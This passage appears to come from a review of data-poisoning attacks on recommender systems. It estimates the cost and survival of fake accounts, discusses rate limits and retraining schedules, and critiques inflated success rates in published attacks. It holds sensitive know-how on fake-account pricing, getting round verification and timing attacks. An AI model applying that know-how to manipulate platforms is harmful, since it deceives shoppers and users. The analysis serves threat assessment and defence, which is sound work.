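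Because Deldjoo and colleagues set the attack size as a percentage of users, larger samples also received more fake profiles. If the number had stayed fixed, larger samples would probably have protected the recommenders more. The percentage also complicates their finding that attacks work better when there are more users for each item. They suggest this is because the target item has fewer rivals, but those samples also had more fake profiles. Even the largest sample had at most 2,500 users, which is tiny for a commercial platform.

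Aiolli and colleagues write that larger systems are clearly harder to influence, but they too set the size of their attacks as a percentage of users. At 5 percent, their attacks added about 24,000 fake profiles to the Netflix data and still failed. This suggests that a large number of fake profiles does not guarantee success against a popular film, at least when the attacker designs them using data from a short crawl. It doesn't show how many profiles an attack on an obscure film would need.

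However, attacks aimed at small audiences can succeed with a much smaller share of fake accounts. Zhang and colleagues promoted crime documentaries using fake accounts that made up only 0.07 percent of MovieLens 20M's users, though they were many relative to that category's audience. In simulation, a handful of ratings was enough to change the status of some Community Notes, even though the whole dataset is large.

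For a seller with an obscure product and a small intended audience, the number of accounts needed may therefore grow slowly or not at all as the platform adds users elsewhere. A few dozen accounts might be enough, which one seller or a small group of real users acting together could manage. But putting a product in front of 1 percent of all users on a platform with a billion users means reaching ten million people, and no experiment described here shows that a few dozen accounts could do that.

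## What fake accounts cost and how many survive

The phone check that most large platforms require costs an attacker between a few cents and about five dollars per account, which is too little to deter someone who needs a few hundred. Compulsory purchases cost much more, as does replacing accounts that the platform removes before training its model. Mao and colleagues use the example of a platform with a million users, where 0.05 percent of users is 500 accounts and 1 percent is 10,000. On rough assumptions, 500 accounts that survive until training cost about $1,100 under lenient rules and $150,000 under strict ones. For 10,000 accounts, the figures are about $22,000 and $3 million.

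### The parts of the cost

To get one useful profile into the training data, an attacker may have to pay for:

- **Registration:** a phone number or other proof of identity, and the attempts that fail.
- **History:** whatever makes the account look established, such as age, followers or past activity.
- **Purchases:** goods or a subscription, where the platform requires them or learns only from customers.
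- **Upkeep:** labour, software and internet connections to keep the account active.
- **Losses:** the accounts that the platform removes too early.

The first four add up to the cost per account, and the last multiplies it:

total cost = N × c / s

N is the number of fake profiles that must be in the data when the platform trains its model, c is the cost per account, and s is the share of accounts that survive until then. If half survive, an attacker who needs 500 profiles has to prepare 1,000. The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as collecting ratings and designing the profiles, which make up a larger share of the total for a small attack than for a large one.

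### Phone verification

Platforms usually text a code to a new user's phone to confirm that a person is opening the account. Some businesses keep thousands of phone numbers and sell access to these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 sellers, concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic, and collects prices from a few of those. The index gives more weight to offers with more codes in stock, so it measures asking prices rather than what buyers pay.

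The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices for the year to July 2025. Worldwide, a code cost $0.10 for X or Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Prices varied more between countries, averaging $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where phone cards cost more and buyers have to show photo identification. Elsewhere, COTSI gives a typical price of around $0.50 per code, so the average depends heavily on which platforms and countries it includes.

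An attacker pays the Japanese price only if the platform makes a Japanese number necessary. Someone can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to reach Americans. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show phone numbers, so an operator who wants to look local needs a local number, and prices for fake accounts on both services rose before national elections. A shop could create a similar obstacle by requiring a local number in each country and training a separate recommender on each country's customers.

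Codes also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90 percent with another, largely because the sellers supplied different kinds of phone number. At $0.26 per code, a buyer who has to pay for failed attempts would spend an average of $1.24 per verified account at a 21 percent success rate and $0.29 at 90 percent.

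A valid code doesn't guarantee an account. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested registration on seven social networks for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. When they registered accounts in the ordinary way, Facebook blocked them, YouTube asked for further phone verification, and Bluesky raised no obstacle. They then wrote a program to open accounts, which worked on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X, but Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the accounts it opened.

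### Purchases and established accounts

Spending rules can add far more to the cost of a fake account than phone checks do. On its US site, Amazon lets customers post reviews only if they have spent at least $50 by card in the past twelve months. Steam, a shop for computer games, withholds some community features from accounts that have spent less than $5. Since 2016, it has also excluded reviews from a game's review score if the reviewer activated the game with a key bought elsewhere.

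These rules protect reviews, but the recommender may be trained on other data. A recommender trained on clicks might accept data from an account that has never bought anything. Poisoning one trained on purchases would cost much more than meeting the $50 rule. A fake profile like those of Huang and colleagues, with 31 items, would cost $310 if each item were a $10 purchase. When Valve introduced a new recommender for Steam in 2019, it said the model learned from how long people had played each game, so a fake profile there would need both the games and many hours of recorded play.

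Mao and colleagues let their attacker either click on items or buy them, and count each click or purchase as one interaction. Both appear as a one in a matrix of ones and zeros, but buying could cost the attacker hundreds of dollars more per account than clicking. A seller who buys the target item from their own shop gets most of the money back after the platform's commission. The filler items come from other sellers, so an attacker can recover that money only by reselling or returning them, and a platform can ignore returned purchases when it trains its model.

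Subscription services charge for time. At $8 a month, 500 subscriptions for three months cost $12,000, although some services allow several profiles per subscription.

There is less evidence on the price of established accounts. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, reports that social media accounts start at $0.08 and cost more if they are older, have more followers or come from certain countries. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that accounts already set up to buy advertising cost much more than ordinary ones, especially on YouTube. Neither source gives a price for accounts with a long and varied purchase history, the kind a shop's recommender would learn most from.

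### Upkeep by language models

Language models have made it cheaper to write posts for fake accounts. In 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to image and video generators and a commercial scheduling tool. Once set up, the system wrote and published posts without human help on every network in their test. Ten euros paid for thousands of images or hundreds of videos.

Language models also make fake reviews cheaper to write. Suppose 500 profiles each contain 31 written reviews, for a total of 15,500. At five minutes per review, a person would need about 1,300 hours to write them all, while a language model could write each one for a fraction of a cent. Attacks that use only clicks or star ratings don't get this saving because they need no text.

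A believable fake account has to behave like a real user as well as write like one. For the NATO centre's report, Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, compared accounts from 2018–2023 with accounts from 2024–2025. The older accounts repeated themselves and mostly interacted with each other, while the newer ones posted less, wrote comments that fitted the conversation, and connected with real users. In a sample of 3,622 profiles that discussed a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22 percent as fake.

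This suggests that automation has made fake accounts more convincing, but Cyabra's own analysts checked the classifications, so the count would miss any accounts that fooled them. The analysis also doesn't give the cost of running an account before and after language models, or compare how long the two kinds survive. The University of Cambridge mentions an earlier study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI for automated conversations. This shows that such networks exist, but not that they cost less per surviving account. The publishing test covered only posting, while an agent in a shop would also have to browse, choose filler items and pay for them.

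### How many accounts last

The best recent measurement of how many fake accounts survive comes from the same NATO centre project. Between September and November 2025, the researchers bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 posts they had created for the purpose. They identified 30,011 fake accounts behind this activity and checked which still existed five weeks after the purchase. On average across the seven networks, 50.4 percent no longer existed, up from 13 percent in 2024.

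The table combines these removal rates with the report's average prices for an ordinary account. The fourth column shows the price divided by the share of accounts that survived, as in the cost formula.

| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Accounts gone after five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 1,788 | 70% |
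| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 | 68% (83% in the report's text) |

Removing accounts raises an attacker's costs only modestly when replacements cost a cent each. An account on X costs less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok, but so many X accounts disappear that the price per surviving account is about the same. On VKontakte, a Russian network, high prices and frequent removals raise the price per surviving account to almost €18. These comparisons are approximate because the accounts on sale may differ from the ones that delivered the engagement.

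The last column matters more to someone poisoning a recommender. On VKontakte, likes and comments from deleted accounts stayed online, and on Bluesky all the fake engagement remained although more than half of the accounts were gone. If a platform trains on interactions from accounts it has deleted, those accounts can still affect the model. A platform can also keep an account open but exclude its interactions from training. In the cost formula, s should therefore be the share of profiles whose interactions enter training, which nobody outside the platform can observe directly.

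The removal rates may also be wrong for an account that an attacker runs for one campaign. The accounts in the experiment worked for many customers, promoting cryptocurrency scams, products and political posts, which gave the networks more evidence against them. But they had already survived long enough for somebody to sell their services, and many new accounts don't last that long. Even when the researchers reported fake accounts, none of the networks removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5 percent.

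An average survival rate also doesn't show the risk of losing nearly all the accounts at once. If each of 1,000 accounts had an independent 50 percent chance of surviving, the attacker would almost always keep between 450 and 550. But accounts from one source often share features that a platform can recognise. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, tracked 27 sellers of fake Twitter accounts for ten months and used what they learned to identify several million accounts from those sellers. Twitter then disabled 95 percent of them. An attacker who prepares twice as many accounts as needed can absorb scattered losses but not a purge on this scale.

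### What platforms' own counts show

Platforms publish how many fakes they remove or block, but little that helps estimate how many survive. Facebook disabled 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, almost as many as it had monthly users. Amazon said it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. To calculate a survival rate, a researcher would also need to know how many fakes the company missed. Removal counts can rise because detection improves or because attempts increase, and one operator who registers the same account a thousand times can add a thousand removals.

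The figures are also hard to compare. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues note that Meta reports removals for Facebook but not for Instagram, and that X's latest report covered 2024. They judged TikTok the most transparent of the seven networks, and it was the only one to respond to their findings. TikTok removed the fake engagement from the posts they showed it but left similar activity on posts they had not shared.

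Meta also estimates that the remaining fake accounts made up about 5 percent of Facebook's monthly users in early 2019 and about 3 percent at the end of 2024, or some 90 million of about three billion. Both percentages are within the range of 1 to 5 percent that most poisoning experiments use, which at first sight seems to make their attack sizes realistic.

But those accounts belong to many people, who use them for scams, spam, followers and politics. In a poisoning experiment, one attacker controls all the fake profiles. If a thousand operators shared Facebook's fake accounts equally, each would control 0.003 percent of users. Meta's estimate shows that a large platform can contain millions of fake accounts despite its checks, which matters for the quality of its data, but it is little help in estimating how many of them one seller could direct at one product.

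### Two budgets

The table applies the formula to a lenient and a strict platform. The lenient platform requires no purchases and accepts a phone code that costs $0.10 and works 90 percent of the time. The strict one requires a phone number at roughly the Japanese price and $50 of spending, the amount Amazon requires for reviews. Survival is near the seven-network average for the lenient platform and near X's rate for the strict one. The amounts for history and upkeep are guesses because none of the price studies measures them.

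| | Lenient platform | Strict platform |
|---|---|---|
| Working verification | $0.11 | $5 |
| History and upkeep | $1 | $5 |
| Required purchases | $0 | $50 |
| Cost per account (c) | $1.11 | $60 |
| Share that survives (s) | 50% | 20% |
| Cost per surviving account | $2.22 | $300 |
| Total for 500 surviving accounts | $1,110 | $150,000 |
| Total for 10,000 surviving accounts | $22,200 | $3 million |

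Phone verification explains little of the difference. If the lenient platform switched to the $5 check and changed nothing else, 500 accounts would cost $6,000 and 10,000 would cost $120,000. A business could afford $6,000 and perhaps $120,000.

The strict total depends on when the platform removes accounts. The formula assumes that the attacker spends the full $60 on every account, including the four in five that the platform removes. If the platform removes those accounts before the attacker buys anything with them, each surviving account costs $50 for verification and upkeep (five accounts at $10 each) plus $50 for its own purchases, and the totals fall to $50,000 and $1 million. Removing accounts after the attacker has made purchases therefore makes attacks more expensive, but waiting also gives the accounts time to influence recommendations.

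If the recommender learns only from purchases and each profile needs $310 of goods, the strict totals rise to $800,000 and $16 million. At these prices, the number of filler items affects the cost almost as much as the number of accounts.

An attacker could avoid most of these costs by renting activity instead of owning accounts. The NATO centre's researchers paid a few hundred euros to have 30,011 different accounts interact with their posts, an average of about 4,300 per network. This weakens the argument that no ordinary attacker could mobilise thousands of accounts. However, the customer chooses only the target, not the filler items. The accounts' histories come from other customers' orders, so a recommender might end up suggesting the target to people who like cryptocurrency promotions. Rented activity may raise an item's visible popularity, but it's poorly suited to attacks that depend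 on carefully chosen profiles.

### Whether an attack pays

*Attacking Recommender Systems* (Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre, 2007) compares what attackers gain from promoting an item with what they spend on inserting ratings. It concludes that outsiders can profit even when each rating costs money. This comparison is more useful than what most later papers offer, since they usually report how far an attack raises the hit ratio but not whether the result is worth the expense.

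But Hurley and colleagues measure attack size by the number of ratings, while attackers now pay for a phone code for each account. Thirty-one ratings require one code if they all come from the same account, but 31 codes if each comes from a different one. The analysis also predates the enforcement that the NATO centre measured in 2025, so its profit figures can't reflect how many accounts attackers now lose.

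The number of sales an attacker needs to break even depends heavily on the platform's rules. Suppose the attacker earns $10 from each sale, and 1 percent of the people who newly see the target buy it. On the lenient platform, the attacker recovers the cost of 500 surviving accounts after 111 sales, which requires 11,100 additional viewers, or 1.1 percent of the platform's million users. On the strict platform, the attacker needs 15,000 sales and 1.5 million additional viewers, which is more than the total number of users. The 10,000-account attack needs 222,000 additional viewers under lenient rules and 30 million under strict ones.

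Even 1.1 percent is more than the largest gain Mao and colleagues achieved against weighted matrix factorization with their smallest budget, which was 0.83 percentage points with seven fake accounts. Applying that result to 500 fake accounts on a site with a million users would be guesswork, but the result suggests that a cheap attack on a $10 product could still lose money.

With a more profitable product that earns $500 per sale, the attacker on the strict platform recovers the $150,000 after 300 sales. At the same 1 percent purchase rate, the product has to reach 30,000 additional people, although fewer people are likely to buy an expensive product after seeing it once. Repeat customers and higher prices would also help the attacker, but a product that disappoints its buyers would soon collect genuine bad ratings.

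## Rate limits and retraining schedules

In the standard experiment, all the fake profiles are added in full on the same day, and the victim model trains once, from scratch. On a real platform, accounts build up their histories over days or weeks while the model keeps training. This delay gives the platform time to remove fake accounts, and the attacker's copy of the data becomes outdated. But fake interactions also affect a model sooner if it trains often, sometimes within minutes.

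### Limits on how quickly accounts can act

In November 2016, Amazon limited customers to five reviews a week of products it could not confirm they had bought from its site (BetaNews, 2016). Each week ran from Sunday to Saturday, and books, music and videos were exempt, according to a company statement quoted by Digital Trends.

Amazon's current *Community Guidelines* no longer contain this cap. Amazon reserves the right to limit an account's reviews if it finds "unusual reviewing behavior", but gives no number. A published number would help manipulators stay just below it. Customers also may not review a product before it arrives, and if Amazon removes an account's review for breaking the rules, that account cannot review the product again.

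A limit per account slows down each fake profile but doesn't stop an attacker from running hundreds in parallel. A limit per product is a bigger obstacle to promotion, because many accounts have to interact with the same product. Amazon's 2016 rules allowed it to restrict unverified reviews of a product that suddenly received a lot of them. A merchant on Amazon's seller forum quoted a notice that, because of unusual activity, only verified buyers could review a product.

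Some limits are stricter for new accounts. In July 2023, Elon Musk announced temporary daily caps on how many posts Twitter users could read, starting at 6,000 for verified accounts, 600 for unverified ones and 300 for new unverified ones. X also requires an account to be six months old before its owner can join Community Notes.

Like Amazon's spending rule, limits on reviews need not affect a recommender that learns from clicks.

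### A six-week attack

Suppose a shop's recommender learns from reviews, and the shop enforces the old Amazon cap of five a week per account. An attacker who wants 500 accounts with 30 reviews each needs six weeks to post them. If the shop updates the model daily, it will change 42 times in that period. Adding accounts doesn't lengthen the attack, because they can all post in parallel, but adding reviews to each account does.

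| Interactions per profile | Weeks at five a week | Daily updates in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 30 | 6 | 42 |
| 185 (Aiolli and colleagues on MovieLens 1M) | 37 | 259 |
| 300 (the most effective length in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*) | 60 | 420 |

The attacker could instead finish in two weeks by using three times as many accounts, 1,500, with ten interactions each. If the attacker kept to 500 accounts and waited, about half of them would be gone after five weeks at the average removal rate that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues measured on social networks.

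Unlike in the laboratory, the order of the interactions also matters. If every account reviews the target last, the model learns only from the fillers for five weeks, and the target then receives up to 500 reviews in one week, the kind of burst that a per-product limit is meant to catch. If the accounts review the target first, they have no fillers yet to connect them with real users.

### How often platforms update their models

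*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the fastest-updating systems in the engineering literature, built at ByteDance, which created TikTok. The system first trains on historical data in a single pass. After deployment, it continues to train on users' actions as they arrive. Every few minutes, it copies the user and item vectors that have changed to the servers that make recommendations. The neural network's weights change more slowly, so the system copies them once a day, when traffic is low.

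ByteDance has a commercial reason to update this often. Liu and colleagues tested several update intervals on a public dataset of advertising clicks, measuring how often the model ranked a clicked ad above an unclicked one. It did so about 79.4 percent of the time without continued training, 79.66 percent with updates every five hours, 79.78 percent with hourly updates and 79.80 percent with updates every half hour. In a week-long test of an advertising model with live traffic, continued training improved the same measure by 14 to 18 percent on each day.

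Two newer papers describe models that are updated daily. In *GenPage* (2026), Netflix engineers describe a single model that builds a member's whole homepage, which they tested on live users. They say that retraining such a large model from scratch every day would be prohibitively expensive, so each day they continue training the previous day's version on the latest data and a sample of older data. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system that handles roughly a hundred thousand requests per second and updates its model daily on the last three days of clicks.

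| System | When new interactions affect the deployed model | Other schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Monolith | Within minutes for user and item vectors | Neural-network weights daily |
| GenPage | Daily | Larger retraining on a long history, at an adjustable interval |
| X-split Argus | After about one to two days | Stored summaries of users' histories daily |

*When to Retrain* (2026), a study of machine learning on changing data, cites industrial reports of retraining pipelines that take hours to days from start to finish. Even with daily retraining, today's model may therefore not reflect yesterday's clicks.

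Updates can also leave out some of the fake data. Monolith gives a user or item its own vector only after it has appeared a certain number of times, a threshold that engineers set for each model. With a threshold of ten, the accounts in the six-week example would have no vectors of their own until the end of the second week. But fake interactions also count towards the target's threshold, so an attack could help an obscure product get its own vector.

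### What frequent updates change for the attacker

An attacker who copies the ratings in week one and finishes in week six has designed the profiles for an outdated version of the platform. Ploshkin and colleagues measured how quickly an advertising model becomes outdated. They froze a new model after training and tested it on data from up to four days later. Its advantage over the production model shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day, which is about a sixteenth of the 0.81 percent reduction in error that the new model achieved in their main comparison.

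If the decline continued at that rate for six weeks, which the experiment did not test, it would total about two percentage points. A six-week-old surrogate might still predict people's tastes well enough to be useful. However, the frozen model received up-to-date histories for every user, which an attacker working from an old copy would lack.

Data on some subjects also goes out of date much faster than data on others. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) trained programs to sort news headlines into categories. A program trained on the latest month recognised 59 percent of world news headlines, while one trained on the latest twelve months recognised only 26 percent. For travel headlines, the extra months raised accuracy from 52 to 62 percent. An attacker's old data would probably lose value faster on a news site than on a film site. This matters little for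 an attack that needs only a list of popular items.

Frequent updates also help the attacker. Someone who poisons a model that trains once a quarter may wait months to learn whether the attack worked, while daily updates allow up to 42 checks and corrections in six weeks. The checks would be noisy, because real users and competitors change the recommendations too. They can also mislead an attacker who looks only at a fake account's recommendations. In Netflix's live test, a member's latest actions quickly changed that member's recommendations, and the effect faded after a day or two. A fake account's recommendations can therefore shift towards the target while everyone else's stay the same.

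*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, 2020) presents an attack that learns by trial and error. It runs its trials on a simulated recommender instead of the live one because platforms restrict how often users can interact and because retraining is resource-intensive. Daily updates that use few resources weaken the retraining argument for simulation, but the limits on interaction still apply.

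For the defender, the benefit of frequent updates depends on how the model trains. If a platform retrains from scratch every night, an account it deletes on Monday has no direct influence on Tuesday's model. If it updates the previous day's model instead, deleting the account keeps its data out of later updates but doesn't reverse the changes it has already caused. To remove those, the platform has to return to an earlier version or wait for a full retraining on cleaned data. Monolith saves a copy of its model every day in case a server fails, but restoring one would also discard what the model had since learned from genuine users.

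### How the effect fades

The share of a model's training data that is fake depends on the period that data covers. In an extreme example from *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), which does not study recommenders, an attacker controls all the data in the last two of 42 training rounds but supplies only 4.76 percent of the total. Suppose fake accounts contribute 1 percent of a shop's interactions for six weeks, after two years of normal activity at the same volume. They make up about 0.05 percent of the full history, but 1 percent of the last three days.

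Giving recent data more weight therefore makes an attack stronger at first but shorter-lived. A simple average shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose a product has received 50 real ratings a week for two years, averaging 3, and then 500 fake accounts all give it a 5 in the same week. The average can either halve a rating's weight every two weeks or count all ratings equally.

| Weeks after the attack | Average if weights halve every two weeks | Average if all ratings count equally |
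|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.49 | 3.18 |
| 2 | 4.19 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 3.85 | 3.17 |
| 8 | 3.31 | 3.16 |
| 12 | 3.09 | 3.16 |

The effect fades in the first version because new real ratings keep arriving. If nobody else rated the product after the attack, the real and fake ratings would lose weight at the same rate and the average would stay at 4.49. This is most likely to happen with obscure products, which attackers have the most reason to promote. A platform that discards all data older than 90 days and retrains from scratch would remove the fake ratings even if nobody else had rated the product.

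*Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction* (2025) shows that incrementally trained models predict clicks less accurately for features absent from recent data, because training no longer adjusts their vectors. If fake interactions have moved an item's vector, it could likewise stay where it is if the item attracts no further activity. One remedy in the paper is to train again on old examples that contain the absent features, but this would also bring back any fake examples the platform had not deleted. Monolith avoids the problem by discarding the vectors of users and items that have been inactive for a set time.

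An attack's effects can also outlast its fake data if real users respond to it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models a shop that periodically retrains its recommender on customers' purchases. With most of the algorithms tested, purchases became more concentrated on a small set of items. The simulation contains no attack, but it suggests how a temporary one could have a lasting effect. If the recommender shows the target item to real customers and some of them buy it, their purchases could keep it recommended after the fake accounts are gone, unless genuine bad ratings counteract them.

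Platforms can use dates as a defence. Wang and Feizi describe an attack by its duration and its earliness, which is how long before the end of data collection it began. Their defence trains a separate model on each month of data and combines the votes of the latest 24. A six-week attack touches two or three calendar months, so it can change at most three votes, however many fake examples it contains. In tests on the headlines, the defence guaranteed an unchanged answer in a sizeable share of cases against attacks lasting as long as six to nine months.

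This would be difficult to apply in a shop, because a product that went on sale six weeks ago is missing from most of the 24 models. The vote would keep it off people's recommendation lists even if it were genuinely popular.

### Poisoning a model that keeps retraining

Few experiments have examined how poisoning develops when a recommender trains repeatedly. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated this on MovieLens 1M with LightGCN, one of the models that Yang and colleagues attacked. Each fake profile contained one target film and 20 popular fillers. The model retrained on the fake interactions, recommended films to simulated real users, and then learned from their responses too. The table shows the target's percentage of places on real users' lists, minus its percentage in a matching run without an attack. Each figure is an average over three target films and five runs.

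| Fake profiles | Obscure films | Moderately popular films | Popular films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 3.53 | 3.41 | 3.55 |
| 30% | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.33 |

A film can appear only once on each list, so if the lists had ten places, as in the paper's main experiments, filling 3.5 percent of places would put it on about a third of them. But at an attack size of 5 percent, the top of the usual range in poisoning research, the attack had essentially no effect. Profiles without fillers had almost no effect at any attack size, which suggests that accounts that rated the target first would achieve little in their first week.

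These profiles were made by hand, and an attack with optimised profiles might need fewer. Repeated training may also not explain the weak results. When Li, Shao and Lyu added similar profiles to a smaller MovieLens dataset and measured the effect without the feedback loop, an attack size of 5 percent raised the target by about 1,250 places in the ranking but put it in nobody's top 20. At 10 percent, the target reached the top 20 for 5.5 percent of users, and at 20 percent it did so for 97 percent. The last figure is far above the result with repeated training at the same attack size, but the datasets and measures differ too much to isolate the effect of retraining. The researchers also report no comparison of different retraining intervals and did not stop the attack to see how long its effect lasted.

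Simpler recommenders were easier to influence. In simulations with 200 users and 1,000 items, including 40 targets, a recommender that favoured popular items gave the targets an extra 47 percent of places on Last.fm data and 2.6 percent on news data. When the researchers increased the number of users to as many as 1,000 without adding items or fake interactions, the gain on Last.fm shrank. This supports the view that a fixed number of accounts achieves less on a larger platform, at least when the catalogue doesn't grow.

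Li, Shao and Lyu also tried lowering the rank of items whose interactions came from coordinated accounts. This reduced the targets' exposure in every setting they tested, but the simulation identified coordinated activity without error. A real platform would have to distinguish such activity from that of fans who all play a new album on its release day.

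## Whether reported success rates are inflated

Most success rates in this literature poorly predict what an attack would achieve on a real platform, and most of the usual laboratory choices inflate them. It is harder to judge whether the rates are also wrong for the experiments that produced them, because few people have repeated those experiments. Some rates are too low, because several well-known attacks did less damage than they could have due to the way their designers optimised them.

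### A gain of 580 times

Fang and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2018 paper that fake accounts equal to 1 percent of users could get an item "recommended to 580 times more normal users in certain scenarios". The figure comes from an attack promoting an unpopular video in the Amazon Instant Video data. The attacker knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its one important parameter, and the recommender does not filter out fake profiles. Adding 51 fake accounts raised the share of users with the video in their top ten from 0.01 percent to 5.76 percent, or about 292 of the 5,073 users.

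The multiple is so large because the starting figure is close to zero. Over ten targets and 5,073 users, 0.01 percent is about five appearances before the attack. An equally strong attack would have shown a gain of about 490 times if there had been six appearances, and about 730 times if there had been four.

Simple profiles also produce large multiples on these data. Fake accounts with randomly chosen fillers reached 3.17 percent of users, more than 300 times the starting figure. Optimising the profiles therefore less than doubled that percentage. The table shows the paper's main multiples beside the hit ratios behind them, in percent, for an undefended recommender that the attacker knows fully.

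| Data and targets | Fake accounts | No attack | Random fillers | Optimised | Gain over no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, random | 9 (1%) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 3 times |
| MovieLens 100K, unpopular | 9 (1%) | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | undefined |
| Amazon video, random | 51 (1%) | 0.19 | 3.77 | 6.25 | 33 times |
| Amazon video, unpopular | 51 (1%) | 0.01 | 3.17 | 5.76 | 580 times |
| Amazon video, random | 152 (3%) | 0.19 | 14.56 | 18.28 | 96 times |
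| Amazon video, unpopular | 152 (3%) | 0.01 | 13.23 | 17.27 | 1,700 times |

On the video data, random and unpopular targets ended up with almost the same hit ratios, but their multiples differ by a factor of about 17.

Newer papers also lead with relative gains. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025) reports a 160 percent improvement over the strongest rival attack when tested on a very sparse dataset. A relative gain alone doesn't show how large the effect is, because a rise from 0.05 to 0.13 percent of users is a 160 percent gain, the same as a rise from 5 to 13 percent.

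### Popular and obscure places on Gowalla

Tang and colleagues compared targets of different popularity on Gowalla, with 131 fake accounts and about 13,100 real users. In their results, the same attack looks very different in relative and absolute terms.

Against weighted matrix factorization, the attack raised the hit ratio of the most popular targets from 10.14 to 14.05 percent, a relative gain of 39 percent. It raised the least popular targets' hit ratio from 0.05 to 1.83 percent, about a 37-fold increase. But the most popular targets gained more users, about 510 compared with about 230 for the least popular. An owner of one of the least popular venues who paid for 131 accounts would have gained fewer than two users per account.

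Even 1.83 percent may depend on a generous definition of a hit, since the main experiments counted a hit when any of five targets appeared in a user's top 50. A recommender that picked 50 of the 14,000 venues at random would include at least one of five targets for 1.8 percent of users. If the comparison by popularity also counted a hit for any of five targets, the attack made the obscure venues about as visible as they would be by chance. Each venue may have reached less than half a percent of users. With one target and a list of ten, the random recommender would score 0.07 percent.

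*Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* describes unpopular items as inherently harder to attack, because the recommender has few interactions linking them to other items. Nazary, Deldjoo and Di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, likewise found popular items easier to manipulate, although their attacker altered items' descriptive tags and used no fake profiles. The opposite belief, that obscure items are easy to promote, rests mostly on gains reported as multiples.

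### The same profiles on a different model

Fake profiles designed for one recommender get their most favourable results when tested on that same recommender. Tang and colleagues therefore also tested their profiles on models other than the surrogate, the model used to design them. They argue that the surrogate and the target may differ but must share similar properties for the attack to transfer.

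In 2018, Fang and colleagues designed fake profiles for a recommender based on random walks through a graph, then added them to the training data of a matrix factorization model. On MovieLens 100K, at an attack size of 1 percent, these profiles raised the hit ratio for random target items (the share of users who were recommended the target) from 1.04 to 1.24 percent. Profiles with random filler items raised it to 1.25 percent. The optimised profiles had reached more than twice as many users as the random ones on the original model, so they lost their whole advantage on the new one. At an attack size of 5 percent they kept some of it, with a hit ratio of 2.26 percent against 1.98 percent for the random profiles.

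Success rates on the video data were very different, but optimisation again added little. With 25 fake accounts, the optimised attack put the target in the top ten for 3.4 percent of users. With 51, it reached 41.6 percent, up from 0.01 percent before the attack. Fang and colleagues describe this as a gain of about 4,000 times, but an attack with random fillers reached 41.4 percent. They suggest that matrix factorization works poorly on such sparse data until the fake accounts give the target many ratings. The average video has only 4.5 ratings, so 51 top ratings make the target one of the few items the model has much information about.

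Changing the victim can therefore raise or lower the hit ratio, depending on the data, but it tends to reduce the benefit of careful attack design. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* also reports that attacks on more recent recommenders lose much of their gain when the victim differs from the surrogate.

### Attacks weaker than they needed to be

Imprecise optimisation lowers the published figures. The attacker's loss L_adv depends on the fake ratings X′ and on the trained model θ\*, which itself depends on X′. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in the fake ratings is

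dL_adv/dX′ = ∂L_adv/∂X′ + (∂L_adv/∂θ\*) × (dθ\*/dX′)

The term ∂L_adv/∂X′ is the direct effect, which exists when a model takes the interactions as input to make predictions. The product term is the effect through training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising one fake rating increases the attacker's loss by 0.2 directly but reduces it by 0.5 through training. Raising the rating helps the attack because it reduces the loss by 0.3 overall, but an attacker who calculates only the direct effect will lower the rating.

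Tang and colleagues found that earlier attacks had left out part of this gradient, and that calculating it more exactly made the attack considerably more harmful. Their own calculation was still approximate on real data.

Li, Di and Chen (2022), in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, identified another waste of effort, which occurs even when the calculation is exact. The attack by Tang and colleagues gives the most weight to users who are unlikely ever to see the target. Its loss for each user is −log p, where p is the target's share after the user's predicted scores are converted into shares that add up to one. The slope of this loss with respect to the target's predicted score is −(1 − p), so a user with p = 0.01 influences the design of the fake profiles with a weight of 0.99, and a user with p = 0.6 with a weight of only 0.4.

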